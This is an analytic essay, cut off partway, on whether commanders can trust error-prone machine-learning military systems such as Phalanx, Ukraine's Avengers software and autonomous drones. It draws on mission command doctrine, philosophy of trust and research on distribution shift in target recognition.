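# Trust in military autonomous systems: whether error-prone AI can earn the confidence that command relies on

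## How military command depends on earned trust

Military autonomous systems are weapons, vehicles and computer programs that carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Some find targets and fire at them. Others sort video, identify vehicles or recommend a course of action to an officer, who then decides. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. The program can go wrong in ways that neither its makers nor its users expected. Commanders have to judge how far to rely on these systems, and reconsider after an error that affects the mission or people's lives.

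Armed forces have long faced the same problem with people. A commander cannot watch every subordinate, so he or she gives more freedom to those who have shown they can use it. The US Army and Air Force describe how this should work in their mission command doctrine. It is harder to say whether that doctrine's idea of trust can apply to a machine.

### Intent from above, decisions below

In mission command, orders state what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The commander also gives an intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) makes initiative a duty. Subordinates who find that their orders no longer fit the situation should try to tell their commander. If they cannot, or if waiting would lose the opportunity, they should act anyway, as long as they stay within the commander's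 intent.

The Army's model case is a letter Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and push as far as he could into enemy country, damaging the resources there. He gave Sherman no plan of campaign and left him "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's own plan as early as possible, which let him check whether Sherman had understood the aim. Sherman sent the plan within the week. In it he promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood the purpose of his part in the campaign.

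Commanders delegate decisions because war is uncertain. Enemies do unexpected things, roads become impassable, units use up supplies faster than planned, and no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to manage it all from a headquarters. Prussian reformers came to this view in the decades after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought that a superior who keeps intervening takes on other people's work, and more of it than he can do. The German army wrote the method, *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888. Better sensors and faster communications reduce some of the uncertainty, but much of it comes from an opponent who is deliberately adapting.

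The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), or AFDP 1-1, describes two cases in which authority stayed at the top, with bad results. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery was shelling French UN troops near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of being called, but the UN official whose approval they needed spent hours looking for a political solution. He agreed around midnight, but bad weather, communications trouble and difficulty finding the targets again led to the mission's cancellation. Many French soldiers were injured in those hours. The second case is Linebacker II, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam in which 24 B-52 bombers were shot down or damaged. Planners in Nebraska sent successive formations over Hanoi from the same direction, at the same altitude and out by the same routes. Crews knew that this was contributing to the losses, but headquarters would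 not listen. The Air Force wants more delegation and chose both cases, and one could find similar examples of delegated decisions that ended badly.

Neither service wants delegation everywhere. The U.S. Air Force excludes missions that require consistency and uniformity, such as nuclear operations and some offensive cyber and space operations, because delegation leaves room for mistakes. The U.S. Army expects tight control of an air assault or a river crossing, where many units must synchronise their movements, and much looser control of a pursuit. Practice also falls short of the doctrine. War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, cites a 2019 article in which General Stephen Townsend and two other officers complained that bureaucracy in garrison often worked against mission command, and the Air Force admits that it centralised for decades while praising decentralisation in its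 doctrine. What follows therefore describes how the services think trust ought to work, which differs from what many officers have experienced.

### How subordinates earn trust

Trust in a subordinate depends first on competence. Army commanders are supposed to assess their subordinates' competence continually, which helps them decide how far to trust each one to carry out orders independently at an acceptable risk. They delegate more authority to subordinates who have demonstrated skill and whose judgment they trust. But trust is only one of ten considerations the U.S. Army lists for choosing a level of control, in addition to the basic facts of mission, enemy, terrain, troops, time and civilians. Others include risk, the unit's training, the rules of engagement, and legal and ethical ambiguity. A commander may trust a company completely and still control it closely as it moves through a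 breach in a minefield.

The Army defines mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners that they are competent and can be relied on. It sees "few shortcuts" to this trust, which people build over time through shared experience and which rests on professional competence, character and commitment. Soldiers have to see a person act on their values before those values earn trust. Commanders learn to trust a subordinate's judgment by watching them perform in uncertain situations, a more demanding test than a familiar exercise.

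Commanders do much of this watching in training, by design. They should use mission orders when mistakes would have minor consequences, let subordinates work out their own solutions, and step in only to avoid a serious problem. They should also stand behind mistakes made in good faith, so that people learn before they go into combat. This works only if subordinates trust their commander too. Subordinates who expect their commander to back a sound decision take more initiative, which gives the commander more to judge them by. The Army also counts two-way communication during shared experiences among the things that strengthen trust.

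According to the U.S. Air Force, nobody can dictate trust; it "must be earned and built over time." Its bedrock is competence and integrity, and "consistently observed competence builds trust." The Air Force writes that "failure on its own cannot be the nemesis of trust," whereas incompetence, dishonesty and pridefulness "quickly erode" it. So a squadron commander who loses aircraft after a sound decision may keep the confidence of superiors, but one who lies about the loss probably will not. A commander who follows this advice has to find out why a failure happened and what it reveals about the person, rather than react to the outcome alone.

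The rule that trust must be earned has an exception in large-scale ground combat, where headquarters regroup units quickly and often, and a battalion may fight beside people it met that morning. Paragraph 1-35 of ADP 6-0 therefore instructs commanders and staffs to "assume a basic level of trust" in the competence of new teams. Their members have come through similar schools, learned the same doctrine and speak the same professional language, which supports a basic confidence that they will work to a common standard "until proven otherwise". This modest, provisional confidence comes from the institution that trained them, since the new team has not yet done anything in front of its new commander to earn it.

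### Authority can pass down, responsibility cannot

Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, but the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for what they do. The Air Force has the same rule. This is a large part of why deciding whom to trust matters so much to commanders, since a colonel who trusts the wrong major will answer for what the major does.

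The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that when superiors hold commanders accountable for things reasonably beyond their control, those commanders learn to protect themselves. They take back authority they had delegated and withhold it, and the habit can spread through a whole command. Staffs that lack trust similarly add reports and control measures. The Air Force wants to link responsibility and accountability without doing so indiscriminately, but it is hard to see exactly where an officer could draw the line in advance.

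If a computer program takes the subordinate's place, the commander still answers to superiors for what happens. But the only people who might answer to the commander are the operator who ran the program, the unit that tested it or the company that built it, and they may be far from the battle. An officer who expects to be blamed for errors that no one could foresee has an incentive to withhold authority, which is what worries the Air Force.

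### Weapons that act and software that advises

Software can play different roles in this arrangement. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. One example is Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since around 1980. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a trigger. The captain delegates the act of firing to Phalanx, within limits that the crew has set beforehand.

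A decision-support system sorts information, identifies objects or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Ukraine's Avengers software is one example. It scans video from drones and fixed cameras inside DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat information system, and marks enemy equipment for operators. According to *Smart weapons*, a statement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on the country's military use of AI, the software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in the video streams, taking 2.2 seconds for each piece. An earlier ministry announcement gives a weekly total in its title, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. These are the ministry's own figures, and the 70 per cent doesn't show how often the software marks a farm vehicle as a target, which an officer deciding whether to fire would want to know. Operators who stop checking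 the marks leave part of the decision to the software, even though it is labelled as support.

Phalanx and Avengers also differ in how predictable they are. Engineers wrote Phalanx's criteria by hand, defining a threat by features such as its course and speed. Someone who knows the criteria can work out in advance how the gun will treat a given radar track, even if the criteria are badly chosen. Avengers learned from examples. Its training platform has a dataset of 5 million battlefield frames in which people had labelled tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft, and the training process adjusted the program until its answers matched the labels. Because no one wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, the developers know what Avengers will do mainly by testing it, and they cannot test it on every vehicle, paint scheme or kind of camouflage the enemy may use.

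Learned software also works inside weapons. The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI Turrets for Autonomous Drone Interception in Combat* (May 2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes gun turrets that autonomously detect, track and intercept enemy drones. It reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed their use at the front. An AI program wrote the summary, so the word "autonomously" is weak evidence that the turrets fire without an operator's approval. If they do, they are autonomous weapons in the full sense.

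Many of the strike drones now in use are partly autonomous. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. The drone then locks on by computer vision and can finish the attack by itself if jamming cuts the link. Because a person chose the target, the drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call the drone back and has to rely on the software to keep following the right vehicle.

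### How much of this is already in use

LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported on 18 August that, according to the same ministry statement, Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and the state's online defence technology market, Brave1 Market, offers 46 AI products to units. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have these capabilities. In September the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), again an AI-written summary, described large trials of drones built to detect and strike moving ground targets on their own. Systems from six of seven companies passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase.

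These numbers count products and are a poor measure of autonomy. The 46 items on the market include optical stabilisation, which steadies a picture but makes no decisions. Outside analysts have been more reserved than the ministry. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached the conclusion in its title in June 2025, though the field has moved since. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration but reported real progress in partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to engage. Even if these cautious assessments are right, officers in a large war are already deciding every day how far to rely on machine-learning software.

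### The argument against

A sceptic can take the services' own account of trust and turn it against these systems. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Command delegates according to trust. Commanders give wider authority to subordinates whose competence and judgment they trust, and keep closer control over the rest.

2. Subordinates earn that trust by demonstrating competence and character. Others have to see both, over time and in uncertain conditions.

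3. A machine-learning system's past performance is weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions. It may have done well on thousands of cases and still fail on one that differs from them in a way nobody thought important, and war keeps producing new conditions.

4. A machine has no character. It has no integrity to show under pressure and no commitment to the mission or to the people beside it.

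5. So a machine-learning system cannot earn the trust that command relies on. Commanders may still use it, as they use other equipment, but they have no basis for widening its freedom as they would for a subordinate who had proved himself.

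## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The sceptic's argument concludes that a machine cannot earn trust, and whether that is true depends largely on what trust means. If trusting something is just expecting it to work, soldiers have always trusted their rifles, and the conclusion is false. If trust requires a belief that the other party cares about the mission, no present machine qualifies, and the conclusion is true almost by definition. Researchers have defended both views and several between them. Their disagreement mainly concerns two of the argument's premises: that subordinates earn trust by demonstrating competence and character, and that a machine has no character to demonstrate.

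### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a definition of trust that is standard in research on organisations. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. An officer who has issued a mission order and lost radio contact with the company carrying it out is in this position. Trust requires willingness, so a colonel who sends an untested company because no other is available takes the same risk without trusting it.

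Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for judging someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the truster. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. These roughly match the U.S. Army's competence, commitment and character. The match between benevolence and commitment is the loosest, since a major can dislike the colonel and still be committed to the mission.

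The definition applies only to a party whom the truster perceives to act "with volition". Someone who mistakenly thinks a drone has intentions could therefore trust it in this sense. Mayer and colleagues also deny that predictability is enough for trust. Their example is a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Because everyone can predict the punishment, nobody risks reporting a problem.

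Engineers and psychologists who study automation needed a definition of trust that covered machines. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system, and the definition does not mention volition. In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which means acting on a system's output or actions.

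Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. A crew can also rely on a system they do not trust, since a commander can order them to use it but cannot order trust. A ship's crew may leave a gun in automatic mode, whatever they think of it, because missiles arrive faster than people can react.

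Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system or person that would justify trusting it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew kept relying on the system, and presumably trusting it, after it had stopped being trustworthy.

### Betrayal and disappointment

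By Lee and See's definition, a machine can ordinarily be trusted, and the sceptic's conclusion looks wrong. The philosopher Annette Baier gives the sceptic a better case in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She argued that we can merely rely on people's habits, fears or interest in profit, but we trust them when we depend on their good will towards us. A shopper who no longer trusts the people around her may still buy food at the local shop, because she expects fear of the security guards to deter anyone from poisoning it.

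Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on anything he felt or owed towards them. Betrayal is possible only where there is trust, while failed reliance leads only to disappointment. The philosopher Zac Cogley explains the difference by what people feel. Someone who feels betrayed thinks that an important relationship has been violated, and disappointment does not involve that thought.

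Edward Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, adds that a person can betray trust while doing what the truster expected, for example by doing it only under coercion. A lieutenant might hold a bridge all night because his sergeant has threatened to shoot him if he leaves. The captain would find the bridge held in the morning but, after learning why, would not give this lieutenant another. The captain cares about more than results, because the reasons behind a good result affect what will happen next time.

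When the Avengers software marks a tractor as a tank, its operator may be angry but has not been betrayed, because by Baier's standard the operator was only relying on it. In her 1991 lectures, published as *Trust*, Baier describes a mother who always leaps to defend her child, as dependably as "a well-programmed robot". Baier thought trustworthiness involved more than such dependability. In her view, to trust people is to let them decide how best to look after something, and to wait a while before asking for an account. Grant gave Sherman very nearly this kind of trust when he assigned him an aim but no plan.

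The discretion that comes with trust has limits. In Baier's view, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if she means well, because nobody entrusted her with the décor. In mission command, the commander's intent sets such limits, and machine-learning systems that act outside their authorised scope fail in a similar way.

Baier's account of trust requires good will towards the person who trusts, but command can do without it. A commander needs subordinates to care about the mission, the law and the people beside them, which they can do without caring for the commander. Nor does a commander need to be able to feel betrayed. Baier's link between trust and discretion does apply to command, and here the sceptic has a point, because confidence that a system will do one known thing is a poor reason to let it choose among many.

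### Knowing what a system will do, and knowing why

*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides by Heather Roff and David Danks, applies a similar distinction to the battlefield. "Thin" trust is knowing what the trustee will do. It rests on predictable and reliable behaviour, and it holds only in familiar contexts. "Thick" trust is knowing why the trustee acts, and it carries over to new situations. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment but thick trust in one another, because conditions in battle change quickly and training cannot cover them all. For example, a platoon leader who knows what her sergeant cares about may be sure that he will hold fire near a school, even if no exercise ever included one.

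Roff and Danks discuss weapons that are more capable than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires. Besides selecting and engaging targets, these weapons recognise a change of context and plan beyond the immediate goal. Roff and Danks thought they were probably a thing of the near future. They argue that such a weapon fits neither of the roles soldiers know how to deal with. Soldiers struggle to predict it as they would a vehicle, because it can do something new even in a familiar setting. They also have little hope of understanding it as they would a comrade, because it has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and talk of reasons may not apply to it at all, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, soldiers will trust a weapon less the more autonomy it has, at least in the near term.

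In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of an officer who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The officer does not know in advance how it will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Danks thinks people would have to understand what the robot prioritises and what actions are available to it to trust it in that situation.

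Roff and Danks's objection applies to some systems much more than others. Phalanx needs only thin trust, and its hand-written criteria make that possible. Avengers does not plan either, so an operator does not need to know its "why" in their sense. But thin trust covers only known contexts, and it is hard to tell when a video frame no longer resembles the ones Avengers learned from. The objection applies most strongly to a weapon that receives an intent rather than a target, a treatment that mission command reserves for trusted subordinates.

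Roff and Danks do not think the barrier is permanent. They suggest three changes that an army may need to combine. A specialist handler could work with the weapon, as handlers work with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The services could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

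The slides' comparison with animals can be taken further. A patrol dog cannot explain itself and has no integrity in the Army's sense, but over months of work its handler learns what distracts it, when it is tired and how it behaves when it has found nothing. Soldiers then follow the dog because they trust the handler's reading of it. So the lack of moral character does not by itself rule out a kind of trust that people build through experience of an animal's stable dispositions. Software has dispositions too, but the parallel is weaker because people are less familiar with the ways it goes wrong than with a dog's, and an update can change them overnight, so the handler has to learn some of them again.

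### Two wingmen

Suppose a squadron commander has two wingmen to assign, a captain and an uncrewed jet that picks out targets with learned software. Each has made 200 decisions about whether a vehicle was an enemy launcher, and each got 199 right. Their errors were the same. Each mistook the raised crane of a friendly recovery truck for a launch rail, attacked the truck, and wounded two soldiers.

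From the record alone, the commander has no reason to prefer either. Both have an error rate of half a per cent, and if the next 200 vehicles resemble the last 200, the best estimate is that each will make one more mistake. Any reason to trust one more than the other has to come from what else the commander can find out about them, and from what that implies about how they would handle vehicles unlike those so far.

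The commander can ask the captain what happened. She may say that she saw a raised arm, that the morning briefing had warned of launchers in that valley, and that she had a doubt but was low on fuel and did not make a second pass. The commander learns from her answer how a crane can be mistaken for a launcher, how the briefing may have influenced her, and how she behaves when she is short of time, all of which bears on her future missions. If she reported the mistake before anyone asked, that counts in her favour. She may also misremember, or shade the story to protect herself, so the commander checks it against the cockpit video and the intelligence officer's notes.

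The jet's log holds the images from its sensors and the score that its software gave to "launcher". Engineers can rerun the same decision a thousand times, with the crane lowered, the sun behind the truck or a fire engine in the truck's place, which no one can do with the captain's decision. The log is also free of the career concerns that might influence the captain's account. But the tests cover only the cases that someone thinks to try, so engineers won't know whether the software would treat a drilling rig the same way until they test one.

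The makers could add a program that produces explanations in words. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warn that such an explanation is a story about a decision and can be compelling but false. People also tell such stories about themselves, but a commander has years of practice in judging when a pilot is doing so and hardly any with software.

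Punishment seems to separate the captain from the jet more sharply. The commander can reprimand the captain or have her court-martialled, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care, whereas the prospect of being grounded gives the jet no reason to do anything. This difference supports the sceptic less than it seems to, however, because Baier treated trust as an alternative to relying on the threat of sanctions. If the captain looks twice only because she fears a court martial, the commander is relying on her fear. A commander who cannot punish a machine lacks a tool that matters most where trust is already weak.

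The captain can promise to take a second look at anything with a raised arm, and if she is conscientious, she will apply that promise to the drilling rig without being told. Engineers can give the jet a rule that blocks any attack on a vehicle with a raised arm until a person confirms the attack. When the captain is exhausted, the rule is probably more dependable than her promise. But the rule will not cover the drilling rig if the software fails to classify it as a vehicle with a raised arm.

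Baier gives an example from private life of a man who remembers a birthday by leaving his bank a standing order for flowers. The flowers will come every year, but no one will decide whether they are still a good idea. A commander mainly worried about recovery trucks might reasonably prefer that kind of automatic arrangement.

The premise about competence and character therefore needs narrowing. Knowing a pilot's character helps the commander predict how she will handle new situations, and gives some assurance that she will be honest about her mistakes. When a task is close to what the wingmen have already done, a record and some firm limits can provide most of the same predictability and assurance. The further the next mission departs from the last 200 decisions, the more the commander loses by having no character to judge by. Present systems seem to have no character, but this supports the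 sceptic's conclusion only for tasks that differ substantially from those the wingmen have already done.

### Equipment, and the people behind it

Defenders of these systems point out that soldiers already depend for their lives on equipment with no character or commitment to the mission, such as parachutes. Balis and O'Neill add that armed forces already let most of their missile defences fire without human intervention. They accept that accidents happen, but argue that in most cases responding late may be more dangerous than the occasional accident, and that these weapons work within narrow limits after rigorous testing. This is a good argument for missile defence, but it does not transfer easily to a jet hunting vehicles on a road full of refugees, where holding fire often does little harm and a mistake is irreversible.

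A retired French colonel gave Balis and O'Neill an example in which equipment alone was not enough to maintain confidence. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the machine-packed parachutes. The army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with one chosen at random. The jump showed the regiments that the person who knew the machine best was willing to risk his life on it, and it gave him a strong reason to maintain it well, although one safe landing is very weak statistical evidence of the machine's reliability.

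Balis and O'Neill build their account around this kind of trust, which passes through people. They first loosen the definition, so that trusting an AI system means having certain expectations of its performance without assuming it has motives. Then they extend it to the organisation around the system, which must earn trust at five points: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the input data, the way the system processes it, the output, and the wider organisation that has to act on that output. They describe the five as multiplicative, so zero trust at any one makes the whole zero. For example, a commander who suspects that the enemy has tampered with the data has no use for an excellent recognition program. If each point could be scored from 0 to 1, five scores of 0.9 would multiply to about 0.59. Balis and O'Neill offer no way to measure any of them, so the multiplication serves as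 a warning.

Balis and O'Neill found high confidence in the decision-support systems then in use in UK defence. They attributed it partly to the algorithms being fairly simple and to the small group of users having either helped to develop them or known the people who had. They call this transitive trust, because users extend to the software the trust they have in its makers, and they expect it to fade as the systems spread and fewer users know a developer. Their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that sells defence technology, and assumes that trust is essential to adopting AI in military decisions. In predicting that transitive trust will fade, however, they describe a weakness in their own remedy.

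A commander who accepts new software because a respected test centre has passed it reasons much as the Army does about newly formed teams, which start with a basic level of trust because of their schooling. The soldiers can then earn trust in their own right by how they handle the unexpected, but the test centre's approval covers only what it tested.

A partial answer to the premise that a machine has no character is that the people behind it do. Evidence about the machine is more believable when test directors report bad results and manufacturers don't hide them. But their honesty cannot help the software handle a vehicle that none of them anticipated.

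A simpler reply is to drop the word "trust". The US National Security Commission on AI, a panel created by Congress that delivered its final report in March 2021, used the term "justified confidence". Taken at face value, this means confidence that the evidence supports, which doesn't require the machine to have a character. The commander of the two wingmen could have justified confidence in both of them for vehicles like the 200 they have seen, and could widen each one's tasks as the evidence grew.

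Whether justified confidence is all that command needs depends on what the commander is delegating. It may well be enough for finding launchers in one valley. But under mission command, commanders also expect subordinates to depart from their orders when those orders no longer fit the situation. Tests give little basis for confidence that a machine will do this well, because by definition nobody foresaw the situation. When Sherman marched into Georgia, Grant's confidence in him rested on years of watching him make decisions rather than on test results. Someone who thinks justified confidence is sufficient can reasonably answer that commanders should not give machines that freedom, but they would then concede most of what the sceptic set out to show.

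Mayer and colleagues report that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust. He thought people were confident when they did not consider alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon, and trusting when they weighed the options and chose one despite the risk of disappointment. By that definition, an officer who has read the test report, considered sending the captain and sent the jet instead has trusted the jet, even if the Commission would not call it trust.

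### Doubts about trust as a goal

Many researchers in this field assume that knowing more about trust will make military AI safer. *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says defence researchers believe that understanding trust in human-machine teams is necessary for the US military to use autonomous systems safely, effectively and ethically. Others think trust is the wrong goal. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2018 that no one should trust AI, or needs to, because engineers can build systems so that people remain accountable when those systems fail.

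Tim McFarland writes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that people who talk about trust accept some uncertainty about what a system may do. Legal discussion usually concerns control, and whether responsible human operators can reliably guide the system's behaviour. These aims can conflict in practice. Each extra confirmation that the commander demands from the uncrewed jet adds a little control by taking away a little of the freedom that trust was supposed to justify.

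*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists three groups that armed forces want to trust these technologies: the personnel who are to use them, the public, and allies. These groups need reassurance about different things. A weapon that hits what its crew intends may fully satisfy the crew and still serve a campaign that the public would reject if it knew about it.

The most recent objection concerns software that advises. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol (2026) criticise the habit of treating AI-assisted decisions mainly as a matter of calibrating trust, which means matching it to how trustworthy the system is. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A program recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground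 and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was well placed, but neither fact shows whether taking the path was a good decision. It might have been better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol argue that matching trust to trustworthiness makes sense only if someone can tell what the correct output was, the standard of correctness stays fixed while the person uses the system, and the goals and options are settled beforehand. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems, where one can list the possible states and consequences. In large-world problems, one cannot list them, and the system's advice may change what the person wants.

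They do not discuss the military, but the distinction applies well there. When Avengers marks a vehicle, a better photograph can show whether it was a tank. But suppose an officer asks a planning program whether to attack a ridge tonight or wait until morning. No one will see how the other choice would have turned out. Even an officer who knows exactly how often the program is right about travel times and ammunition could lose a battalion attacking a ridge that was not worth taking.

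Benk and Sokol want designers to look beyond the choice between options to two higher levels of the decision. The first is how to decide. Accepting a program's recommendation is only one method, a form of delegating, and another is to take a small step first, such as sending a patrol up the ridge. The second is what the goals and alternatives are, and here they think software might help a person without making the choice.

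Their short paper is conceptual, with no experiment of its own, and claims less than its title might suggest. They accept calibration for well-defined problems and deny that they are calling trust irrelevant. They also acknowledge that judging decisions by the quality of the process is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Armed forces may have less trouble with this than most, as the U.S. Air Force already expects its commanders to ask whether a decision was sound even when it turned out badly. The case for matching trust to performance therefore survives their criticism for recognising objects, but it looks much weaker for recommending courses of action, because a commander will seldom have a list of right answers to check the recommendations against.

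### Delegating to something that cannot answer for itself

Danks told Increment that in modern Western militaries, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if something goes wrong, as a commander is for subordinates, so armed forces have a strong reason not to use such weapons unless they really trust them. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade over a "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may be properly to blame for what a learning machine does, though Balis and O'Neill note that legal scholars have challenged this idea. Even if the law can always find someone to blame, a commander may wonder whether it was reasonable to delegate to something that can never be called to account.

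A subordinate's duty to answer for her decisions helps the commander. It makes the captain take more care, and it obliges her to give an honest account when something goes wrong. With the jet, engineers and testers have to take that care in advance, and the log provides the record of what happened. Balis and O'Neill mention systems that monitor themselves and alert an operator when incoming data begins to differ from what they have met before. This is similar to a subordinate admitting that a task is beyond her, and the warning may be useful to a commander whether or not it reflects honesty.

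It therefore seems reasonable to delegate to the jet when a person can answer for each way it is likely to fail. The manufacturer answers for the training data and for disclosing known weaknesses. The testers answer for the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, places and conditions in which they tested the system and others authorised its use. The operator answers for keeping the jet inside that envelope, and the commander for sending it on this mission rather than another. If the testers never tried a vehicle with a crane, they must largely explain the attack on the recovery truck. If they tried one, saw the error and reported it, whoever sent the jet to a valley where recovery trucks were working must explain the attack.

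This arrangement fails when the machine has to exercise judgment that no one examined beforehand. A robot clearing a room has to decide who is hostile. If it decides wrongly in a situation unlike any test, the manufacturer and the testers can truthfully say they never vouched for its judgment there. The officer who sent it has to answer for a choice he or she did not make and could not have predicted. A human lieutenant might choose just as badly but could be asked to explain the decision.

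As a remedy, Danks proposes in the Increment interview that a person make a go or no-go decision before the system starts, after properly examining the machine and its surroundings, since it may be impossible to recall it later. This gives the officer a definite decision to defend on the evidence available at the time. It works only if the officer can tell whether the surroundings suit the machine. Danks thinks developers are very good at making systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making systems that recognise which context they are in. The officer therefore has to recognise the context, but a loitering weapon may fly for hours after the decision, over ground that has since changed.

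Decision-support software leaves the final choice to an officer, who can explain it, but Balis and O'Neill doubt that this avoids the problem as fully as people suppose. They ask whether a human decision to kill involves more human agency than a machine's if algorithms have found, sifted and interpreted all the data behind it. An officer with a minute to decide and one marked vehicle on the screen can explain why he or she relied on the mark, but probably cannot say why the software marked that vehicle or what it left off the screen.

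## How machine-learning systems fail

An officer who relies on a mark on a screen usually cannot say why the software put it there, and its developers may not know either, because of the way such software learns. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain this to military readers with a simple curve. Suppose a quantity follows a parabola, but an engineer has only eleven slightly inaccurate measurements of it. Machine learning fits a flexible curve to those points. The curve stays near the parabola where the points are close together, but where two neighbouring points are far apart, the data do not constrain the curve between them, and it can stray far from the parabola. The curve still has a value in that gap, so the program gives an answer there as readily as anywhere else.

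Software that recognises vehicles fits something like this curve to thousands of pixel values at once, so nobody can plot it and look for the gaps. No theory predicts how well a particular model will do, so developers test it on data they held back from training and assume that later inputs will be similar.

Hand-written rules such as those in Phalanx also fail, but an engineer can read them and foresee the mistakes, whereas a learned model has no list of rules to read.

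### New ground and new angles

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. A military example comes from a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data.

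That figure is a general's rough estimate for one experimental program, from nearly five years ago. Newer research has measured the same kind of failure more carefully. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern neural network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. The training images showed the vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on images from those two scenes that were not used in training, but 22.8 per cent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time, so the network had learned something about the vehicles, but much less than its first score suggested.

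Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. When the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the images over more angles didn't help, because it left fewer at the angle that mattered most.

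The Air Force test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so Simpson's account doesn't show how much each contributed. Shaya's results make it plausible that the angle alone caused much of the failure, although they come from radar images of cars and lorries, which are only loosely comparable. The usual remedy is to collect more varied data. This is harder for armed forces than for makers of driverless cars, because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every side, as anyone can with pedestrians and traffic lights.

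### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

Training adjusts a model towards whatever separates the categories in its examples, which sometimes isn't the object itself. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, has been the main test of radar target recognition for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on it. He then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel border of ground. A network trained and tested on these borders still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

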